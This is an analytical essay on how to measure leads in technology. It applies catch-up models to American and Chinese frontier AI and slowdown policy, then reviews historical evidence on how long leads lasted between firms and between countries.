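A claim that one AI developer is six months ahead of another usually means that the follower's models now match the leader's models from six months ago. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that China's best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Such a figure doesn't show how much better the leader's models are today, or how long the follower would need to match them if the leader stopped. Two followers that are both six months behind can need very different amounts of time to catch up.

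### Closing part of the distance

Economists' standard way to describe a follower that learns from a leader comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why education helps an economy grow. They thought educated managers and farmers adopted new techniques sooner, so they compared the best technology available, T, with the technology in use, A.

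In their simplest model, the technology in use trails the best available by a fixed number of years. Nelson and Phelps found this unsatisfactory, partly because the delay would be the same however profitable the unused techniques were. They therefore proposed that users close a fixed share, φ, of the remaining distance each year:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year and users close 5 percent of the gap each year. If the best technology is 40 percent better than the technology in use, closing 5 percent of that gap improves the technology in use by 2 percent, just enough to keep pace. Users improve faster than that when the gap is wider and more slowly when it is narrower, so the gap settles at 40 percent and never closes. In general it settles at λ/φ, where λ is the growth rate of the best technology and φ is the share of the gap that users close each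 year.

At 2 percent annual growth, a 40 percent gap is about 17 years of progress. If the best technology improves by 4 percent a year instead, the gap settles at 80 percent, which is only about 15 years of progress at the faster rate. Faster growth therefore leaves the follower further behind in performance but fewer years behind.

The two models also differ in what happens if the best technology stops improving. With a fixed delay of 17 years, users catch up after 17 years. If they close 5 percent of the gap each year, it halves about every 14 years but never fully closes. Nobody could tell the models apart while the best technology was improving steadily, because in both, users stay a constant number of years behind.

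### Adding the follower's own research

Nelson and Phelps were writing about adoption. A rival producer also does research of its own, so it can finish catching up even if there is less and less to learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combined the two sources of progress in a model of frontier AI. With the follower's own research held at a steady pace, the model is

dB/dt = a + δ(F − B)

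F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's. Each month, the follower's capability grows by an amount a from its own research, plus a share δ of the gap F − B. Gan calls the second part diffusion, meaning that knowledge passes from the leader to the follower's developers.

Gan separates three measures of a lead. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower on one date, F − B. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving.

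To find the catch-up time, suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The gap, G, then shrinks as fast as the follower advances:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes a share of whatever is left. The gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of the follower's progress by diffusion to its progress by own research at the moment the leader stops. Taking logarithms gives

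catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

If the follower was keeping pace until then, both sides were advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time ÷ calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a u of zero, and its catch-up time equals its lag. The more it depends on the leader, the longer its catch-up time is compared with its lag.

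Gan applied this to a follower with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. The follower was making 3.9 units of progress from diffusion for each unit from its own research, so about 80 percent of its progress came from the leader. The table shows what happens in this example after the leader stops, with capability measured in months of the leader's earlier progress.

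| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers half the distance in less than four months and needs more than eight for the rest. By the end it is advancing at a fifth of its original speed.

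The 80 percent figure is calculated from two judgments, the lag and the catch-up time. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gave a range of four to eight months for the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would mean that 94 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader, while an eight-month lag would mean 58 percent. The result cannot serve as evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American ones until both inputs are better known.

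The result also depends on the assumption that learning from the leader slows as the gap closes. This is plausible for distillation, since a student model has less to gain from a teacher that is only slightly better, but less plausible for stolen model weights, which could let a follower catch up almost at once. If the follower reproduced each of the leader's models six months later, as in Nelson and Phelps's fixed-delay model, it would catch up six months after the leader stopped improving.

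### The same lag with a different follower

In Gan's full model, the follower's research speeds up over time because its compute doubles every six months and better models make its research more productive. Gan fitted this version to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, then varied how much the follower depends on the leader. Every follower in the table starts six months behind.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time in months |
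|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |
| None, and the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |

The last follower needs less than six months because it has more compute now than the leader had while making the same progress. Someone who knew only the calendar lag would treat all five as equally close rivals.

The comparison gives some support to Parrack's emphasis on compute. In Gan's model, a follower short of compute can stay close behind a moving leader by learning from it, but has to close the remaining gap mostly through its own research.

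Catch-up time can also fall while the gap stays the same. If both sides stopped improving their models for a year but kept adding chips, the follower could then close the original gap in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need 5.7 months.

### When progress speeds up

A constant calendar lag means a constant gap in capability only if the leader advances at a steady speed. If progress accelerates, the leader achieves more in its latest six months than in the six before, so a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability.

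Gan's model covers the period between two milestones, AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway from the first to the second, and 18 months to get all the way. If a follower stays exactly six months behind on the same path, the gap in capability still grows. It is about a tenth of the distance between the milestones in month 6, a fifth in month 12, and seven-tenths in month 18, when the leader reaches the second milestone.

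If the gap had stayed at a tenth, the lag would have shrunk to about ten days by the end. A follower could therefore cut its lag from six months to three while the gap stayed the same or even widened. If AI progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, as Amodei thinks, a six-month lag now means a larger difference in capability than it did two years ago.

How much larger the gap is depends on the scale. Gan assumed the shape of the path between the milestones, and a different index of capability would give different gaps. Even with steady growth of 2 percent a year, the gap widens in absolute terms but stays constant in percentage terms. The calendar lag avoids part of this problem because it requires only that we can recognise when two models are equally capable, which is one reason it is so widely used. But it doesn't show what the leader can do with its extra capability.

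### How far a leader can slow down

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but by no more than the American lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that a longer slowdown would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

A leader six months ahead can delay for six months without losing its lead if the follower keeps its present speed whatever the leader does. In Gan's example, however, most of the follower's speed comes from the leader, so a leader six months ahead could stop for almost a year before losing its lead. The length of the lead can also overstate how long the leader can safely stop. Against the follower with equal compute, stopping for six months would be enough to lose the lead.

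In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests speed limits on AI development. He calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His proposal raises the question of what happens to a leader that slows down without stopping.

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed v. The gap then changes by v − a − δG a month, and it settles where these terms balance:

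G = (v − a)/δ

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes. It can learn from the leader only while it is behind, so once it drew level it would have to rely on its own research, which is no faster than the leader's. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

In the 80 percent example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow to a quarter of that speed and stay ahead indefinitely, though only by a small margin. The table shows where each measure of the lead would settle.

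| Leader's speed | Capability gap, in months of full-speed progress | Calendar lag in months | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Half | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Quarter | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

After a year at half speed, the leader would be six months behind its original schedule and, on the simple reading, would have used up the whole budget. In the model, it is still ahead by three months' worth of full-speed progress. After a second year, it is 12 months behind schedule but still ahead by 2.4 months' worth. The follower's own research limits how slowly the leader can go, rather than the total delay the leader can build up.

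Amodei's broader point still holds, because slowing down uses up some of the lead. At half speed, the calendar lag falls by only a quarter, but the gap falls by more than 60 percent and the catch-up time by more than 40 percent. A government watching only the lag would underestimate how much of its lead it had given up. It would also have less time to recover from a mistake, such as misjudging the quality of its rival's research.

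In the full model, the leader can slow down even more. At full speed it devotes half its compute to research that makes its models more capable. Gan calculates that it could cut this to about 0.9 percent of its compute and still not be overtaken, although at 0.5 percent the follower would pass it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because the fitted follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace at the same capability. That figure comes from the same two judgments about lag and catch-up time, so it would be unwise to base a policy on it. By the same calculation, a leader facing a follower with equal compute could not slow down indefinitely without being overtaken.

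Gan also fixes the follower's behaviour in advance. A real rival might respond to an American slowdown by spending more on chips and research, which would shorten its catch-up time. Or it might slow down too, if it had been racing mainly because it feared falling behind.

Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible so that democracies have "breathing room" to slow down. In Gan's simple example, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent would add about 0.6 months to the follower's catch-up time. In the full model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Gan uses these changes to represent better protection of research secrets and restrictions on hardware, but does not estimate what either would cost or whether it would work.

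ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion about slowing down without using Gan's model. It argues that limits on American developers' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have less new work to follow. It also considers letting American companies keep building models but making them wait longer to release them. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, then delaying releases by six more months would slow them by roughly as much as it appeared to shrink the lead. An index that compared only released models would show the American lead shrinking, even if the companies' unreleased models were as far ahead as before.

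## How long leads have lasted between firms

In Gan's model, a follower advances by learning from the leader and by doing its own research. Economists have studied this process among ordinary companies by measuring how soon firms find out about a rival's new product, how long they take to copy it, and how long the first seller keeps its lead.

### Finding out and copying

Firms rarely keep secrets from each other for long. In 1985 Mansfield reported, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

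Engineers pass some of this information to one another. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, notes that engineers often can't find the specialised know-how they need in publications, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors. Information also spreads when employees change jobs and when firms take rivals' products apart.

Copying a new product takes longer than finding out about it. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about the legal imitation of 48 new products. They published the study in 1981, and Mansfield (1984) summarises it in *R&D and Innovation*. On average, an imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long, counting everything from early research to building a plant and starting to sell. The cost ratio varied considerably between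 products.

Suppose a product takes its inventor four years to develop. An imitator then needs 2.8 years, so the inventor has the market to itself for that long if the imitator starts on the day the product goes on sale. If the imitator hears of the project and starts two years before the launch, the lead shrinks to about ten months. The real lead would probably be longer, because an imitator that starts early has no finished product to study.

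Patents did less to slow imitation than economists had assumed. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the patented innovations in the sample within four years. For 23 of 33 products, firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 percent, though for six products patents at least doubled it. The drug industry relied on patents much more than the other industries did. Jovanovic and Wang (2025) point out in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* that where patents don't work, innovators have to recover their investment during their lead time.

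Rivals also copy sooner than they used to. In *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the first sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major innovations. This gap averaged almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first seller's cost advantage. Larger markets also contributed to the change.

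A competitor's arrival ends a monopoly, but it doesn't show that the competitor's product is as good or that customers will switch to it.

### What the first seller gains and gives away

Firms benefit from order effects when they use a technology early. The benefit of selling it first is called first-mover advantage. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traced this advantage to three sources: technological leadership, control of scarce inputs, and customers' costs of switching to another seller.

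A firm can gain a technological lead from patents or from what it learns through production. Suppose each doubling of a firm's total past output cuts its cost per unit by 20 percent. A leader that has made 8,000 units is three doublings ahead of a follower that has made 1,000, so the follower's cost per unit is nearly twice as high (1/0.8³ = 1.95). If both firms then make another 40,000 units, their totals are 48,000 and 41,000, and the follower's cost is only about 5 percent higher. The leader's advantage is largest early on, when it can use low prices to keep the follower from growing.

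The follower can also skip part of the learning curve by using the leader's experience. Lieberman found strong learning effects in 39 chemical industries, yet latecomers still entered because knowledge of the production processes had spread.

A first mover that secures scarce inputs, such as raw materials and good locations, leaves later firms with worse ones or higher prices. Switching costs arise when customers have trained their staff on a product or bought software that works only with it. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each customer as more people use it.

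Going second also has benefits. The first mover pays to educate customers and find out which designs don't work, and the follower gets many of those lessons free. A follower can also wait for a new technology that makes the leader's investments obsolete. The leader may hesitate to adopt it because it would compete with the leader's existing products. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, which pioneered the minicomputer and failed when personal computers took over.

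### How often pioneers stay in front

Early surveys suggested that being first to market was very rewarding. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* summarises studies of one large business database. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants.

But the database included only businesses that had survived, and more than half of them classified themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used books and magazines written when each market was new. They identified the first seller for 36 of the 50 kinds of product they studied, which ranged from chewing gum to video recorders.

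| | First firm to sell | Market leader during early growth |
|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. In those newer markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years, but a few led for much longer, which raised the average to 12.

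Counting failed pioneers explains about half of the difference from the earlier surveys. The surviving pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample had an average market share of 19 percent. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest comes from successful early followers describing themselves as pioneers.

The results depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines because it began selling them in 1950, nine years before Xerox. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis reply to this kind of objection that if markets are defined narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage. Their sample also favours pioneers, since they deliberately included seven markets with famous ones.

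Golder and Tellis measured market share rather than profit, so a pioneer that lost its lead or failed might still have earned enough to justify its investment. Lieberman and Montgomery describe work by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Their data came from the same database of surviving firms, so this result may also overstate how well pioneers did.

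Some leads in market share last for generations. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, including Campbell's soup and Wrigley's chewing gum. Few of these brands had been first to market, and their leads didn't depend on knowledge their rivals lacked, since many companies could make soup. Pioneers did worse where products changed faster. In durable goods such as dishwashers and cameras, 67 percent of pioneers failed, compared with 28 percent in goods such as detergent and soft drinks.

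### Why followers need research of their own

Leaked information is useful only to a firm that can understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so doing research helps a firm learn from others' discoveries as well as make its own.

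In their model, the knowledge a firm gains in a year is

z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is the firm's own research and R is its rivals' research. θ is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm can use only a fraction, γ, of the leaked research and outside knowledge, and γ rises with M.

Suppose ten units of outside knowledge are available. A firm that does two units of research and absorbs 20 percent of the outside knowledge gains four units in total. If doubling its research to four units lets it absorb 50 percent, it gains nine. A firm that does no research may gain almost nothing, even if its rivals publish everything.

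This complicates Gan's calculation, which treats the follower's own research and its learning from the leader as separate. If a 10 percent cut in research also made the follower 10 percent worse at learning, the cut would add 1.3 months to the catch-up time in his simple example, instead of 0.6. By the same logic, a follower that invests heavily in research gets better at both inventing and imitating.

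### The best firms and the rest

Evidence from the twenty-first century suggests that many firms have stopped keeping up with the leaders. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an OECD study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8 percent a year among the leaders and 0.6 percent among the rest. At those rates, the leaders' productivity relative to the others rose by about 30 percent in 12 years. The gap widened even more in services.

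The firms in the top 5 percent changed over time, so a widening gap doesn't by itself mean that the same firms stayed ahead. But the study also found that firms in the top group were increasingly ones that had already been in or near it. The gap grew most in service industries that governments had done least to open to competition.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), used a model to test which changes since about 1980 could best account for growing market concentration, higher profit margins and fewer start-ups in the United States. In the model, each industry has a leader and a follower, who can catch up by innovating or by picking up the leader's knowledge. Slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers explained more of the trends than changes in taxes, research subsidies or the cost of starting a business.

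Akcigit and Ates infer the slowdown from its effects, since nobody can observe the flow of knowledge directly. A force missing from the model could produce similar effects. As a more direct sign, they note that patents have become concentrated in the firms that already hold the most.

These findings and Agarwal and Gort's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Agarwal and Gort used data ending in 1986 and measured how soon the first few competitors arrived. The OECD study compared leaders with all the other firms in their industry. Two or three strong rivals could match a leader within months while thousands of other firms fell further behind.

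### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

For many years, even the strongest rivals of the Dutch company ASML have not matched its most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006. As of 2025, no other company had sold an EUV machine for making chips, although its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon had both worked on the technology.

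The basic principle of EUV lithography is public. To make EUV light, a laser hits tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with extremely smooth mirrors. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the laser, respectively. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the American firm that developed the light source. Even with these partners, ASML took until about 2019 to get from the first prototypes to machines that chipmakers used in mass production.

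A rival would have to reproduce the suppliers' skills as well as ASML's, and much of that knowledge comes from years of fixing problems in working machines. Export controls also keep the machines out of China, so Chinese engineers have less chance to study one. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet produced working chips. The optics were among the hardest parts to reproduce. Hiring experienced people evidently helped the team, but it could not replace the suppliers.

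Dependence on other companies doesn't always favour the leader. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor of several generations of lithography machines. Firms that were first with a new generation did badly when other companies were still struggling to make the masks and light-sensitive coatings it needed. ASML's network of suppliers protects it now because the parts work together, but getting them to do so took years of expensive delay.

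### What separates short leads from long ones

A lead tends to be short when a rival can learn most of what it needs from the finished product and buy the remaining inputs on the open market. Mansfield's figures apply to this situation. A lead lasts longer when the essential knowledge lies in a production process, a workforce or a group of suppliers that a rival can't obtain. Rivals that do little research of their own take longer still to catch up, because they can't use much of what leaks.

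A new generation of technology can end a lead that looked secure. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile phone companies whose early start in second-generation networks had given them larger market shares and higher profits. Both advantages disappeared when third-generation networks arrived.

A leader can survive such changes if each generation helps pay for the next. Samsung did this in memory chips, according to research that Lieberman and Montgomery cite. It was first with successive generations, earned high profits before competitors arrived, and used them to develop the next generation first.

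Nobody has tested all of these features together, and the long leads are famous partly because they lasted. A firm might have had equally skilled workers and exclusive suppliers and still lost. It would be as easy to overlook as the failed pioneers were before Golder and Tellis searched for them.

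## How long countries have led in general-purpose technologies

Companies often copy a rival's new product within a few years, but countries have usually taken much longer to start using one another's technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

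That average includes the poorest countries as well as the leader's closest rivals, and it measures use rather than production. We therefore can't use it to work out how long one industrial power stayed ahead of another, and have to look at particular cases instead.

### Dating a technology's arrival

Records rarely show when somebody in a country first used a telephone or a steamship, so Comin and Hobijn estimated that date from later figures on how much each country used the technology, such as the tonnage of its merchant fleet.

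Their model treats a technology as a series of improving versions. A country that has just adopted the technology has few versions, so each new one adds a lot. Decades later it has many, and another adds little. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then settles into a steady trend. Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the curve is

log of use = A + Bt + C ln(t − T)

where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. A reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, and B is the steady trend. The last term adds C/(t − T) to each year's growth. If C is 1, use grows by an extra 10 percent a year when the technology has been in the country for ten years, but by only an extra 2 percent after fifty. Of two countries that are otherwise alike, the one whose use is slowing down more sharply adopted the technology more recently.

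Comin and Hobijn estimated B and C from American data, assumed they were the same everywhere, and then found A and T for each country. A draft of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives these dates for steam and motor ships, counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788.

| Country | Estimated year of adoption | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 |
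| Japan | 1901 | 113 |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 |

These dates describe how each country's fleet grew, not when its first steamship sailed. Japanese companies were running steamships well before 1901, but Japan's fleet grew like that of a country that had started then. The curve also fits Japan poorly, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of its merchant ships. Across all the technologies, Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of their 1,278 estimates and set aside the rest as implausible or too imprecise.

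Countries have adopted newer technologies much sooner after their invention. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the data, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lags were already shrinking at about the same rate before 1950, so digital technology did not start the trend. Trade in machinery is one channel that doesn't depend on digital technology. Stokey notes that developing countries import much of their equipment from advanced ones, and the technology comes with it.

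In Comin and Hobijn's model, each year of delay in adopting technologies lowers a country's income by about 2 percent, so a country that adopted everything 20 years after the United States would be about a third poorer. On this basis, they attribute at least a quarter of income differences between countries to differences in adoption lags. The calculation takes the lags as given, although poverty may itself lengthen them.

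### Arrival is not equality

In this sense, a country has adopted the telephone once a few offices in its capital have one. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) therefore separated a technology's date of arrival from its intensity of use, which is how widely people use it after it arrives. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries.

The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles, which date from 1779, to 49 years for the telephone and six for the internet. The lag fell faster outside the West, so differences in arrival dates narrowed, but differences in how intensively countries used the technologies grew. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western ones, and a technology from 1980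 about 25 percent as intensively.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Differences in intensity of use could still grow from older technologies to newer ones, because poor countries gradually closed only part of the gap in each technology, and the part they seemed unlikely to close was larger for newer ones.

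Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the way technologies spread accounts for about three-quarters of this increase. The gap widened in the nineteenth century mostly because technologies arrived late outside the West, and in the twentieth mostly because they were used less intensively there. Their measure of intensity includes the effect of anything that holds back a particular technology in a particular country, such as a lack of roads for cars or of credit to buy them, so it can't show which obstacle mattered most.

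More recent technologies may have broken the pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They again found a growing gap in intensity for inventions from before 1990. For mobile networks the gap shrank, and developing countries scored 35 percent higher than advanced ones on 4G. However, the mobile data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so people in poor countries may still have used the networks less.

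### Britain's machines and its bans

In the late eighteenth century, Britain led the world in steam engines and textile machinery. It had many clockmakers, millwrights and foundry workers who could build new machines and keep them running. France had inventors of similar talent but fewer people who could turn their ideas into working equipment.

The British government tried to keep this lead by law. A 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and punished anyone who tried to entice them, according to a book extract published by Grove Atlantic. Parliament first worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers, then extended the bans to textile tools and machinery. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reports that skilled workers could not legally leave until the mid-1820s and that exporting textile machinery was illegal until 1843.

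Many workers left anyway. William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799, and his son John later founded a large industrial business there. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and had copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so Britain's lead in this technology lasted about two decades over American producers and about three over Belgian producers.

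The historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which helped to run the bans. He concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on his work, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance, and that customs officers were too few and too weak to stop them. The post contrasts this with present-day American export controls, which many foreign companies obey for fear of penalties, so Britain's failure doesn't show that a modern state would fail too.

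In many cases, emigrants mattered more than smuggled machines. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers who had the machinery or designs often made little progress until experienced British engineers came to help. Even with that help, a new industry took time to establish. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* found that entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted only parts of the British technology, and that the timing depended on their markets and technical obstacles as well as the bans.

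The export ban may even have helped foreign producers catch up. In a parliamentary debate of 1826, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member said that British machine-makers had orders worth £20,000 that they couldn't legally fill, and that their best workers were emigrating to build the same machines abroad. He was arguing for repeal and had reason to stress the harm, but the logic is sound, because a foreign mill that couldn't buy a British machine was a customer for anyone who could copy one. The ban delayed the adoption of British machines but made it more profitable to compete with them.

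By then the government had changed its mind about emigration. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, William Huskisson and other ministers who followed Adam Smith's economics accepted in 1824 that it was unjust to stop people from moving. Nobody knows how much sooner other countries would have industrialised without the bans. The bans may have gained Britain some years, but they didn't prevent its closest rivals from catching up.

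### Chemicals, machine tools and the dynamo

Leadership in the next group of technologies was divided. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856. German companies took over the industry within a few decades, and by the First World War they supplied most of the world's synthetic dyes.

American firms moved ahead in machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. They designed specialised machines that made parts uniform enough to be interchangeable. Gunmakers used these methods first, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. In the mid-1850s, about a decade after Parliament ended the ban on exporting machinery, the British government bought American machines for its own rifle factory at Enfield.

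Germany and the United States were both early leaders in electricity, but for a long time neither gained much from it. The economist Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then rose rapidly in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's stations opened.

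Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrifying. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often in buildings several storeys high. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

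The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a profitable factory for this, so much of the change had to wait for new construction. David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Other changes may have contributed, since industries that bought more motors were probably modernising in other ways too.

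David wrote the article partly in answer to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If a technology takes 40 years to raise productivity, a country would gain very little by inventing it two or three years before its rivals, and far more by rebuilding its factories ten years before they do.

### Which country rises

Scholars who study the rise of great powers have usually focused on new industries. According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. In his doctoral thesis (2021), which he developed into the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues instead that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whether or not it invented the technology.

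Wide adoption of a technology could add more to a country's output than growth in a single new industry. If a new industry makes up 2 percent of output, doubling its size adds 2 percent to the total. A technology that raises output by 10 percent across 60 percent of the economy adds 6 percent. The gains from wide adoption arrive later, however, because many different users have to change how they work.

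In Ding's theory, general-purpose technologies spread faster mainly where there is a broad base of engineering skill. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a technology, but thousands of ordinary engineers have to adapt it to farms, factories and offices. Britain's mechanics' institutes taught working people in the evenings, and in the computer age universities created computer science degrees. Ding expects the United States to be better placed than China in AI because its base of engineering skill is broader.

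His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reviewed the book in a roundtable to which Ding replied, and they describe the cases as follows:

- **Britain, First Industrial Revolution:** Britain spread machinery and the factory system across many trades, with the help of a large group of mechanical and civil engineers.
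- **The United States and Germany, Second Industrial Revolution:** Germany had the more celebrated chemists, but American firms spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across more industries, and the United States took the lead in productivity.
- **The United States and Japan, computing:** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, but American firms computerised more of their economy, especially services, and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

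The British case does little to help us choose between the theories, because Britain both dominated the new cotton industry and spread machinery widely. The German case is more useful but still ambiguous, because before 1914 the United States also led the world in making steel and cars. A supporter of leading-sector theory could therefore argue that it explains the American rise too.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the case of Japan. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) describes how much American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan's strength in electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. If dominance in new industries were decisive, Japan should have become that power, but it did not.

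David Kang, a political scientist in the roundtable, thinks Japan was too small and would have needed three times American income per person to match the whole American economy. He also blames Japan's failure to reform for its later stagnation, when its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding answers that Japan had about half of America's population, not a third, and that its challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output about 71 percent.

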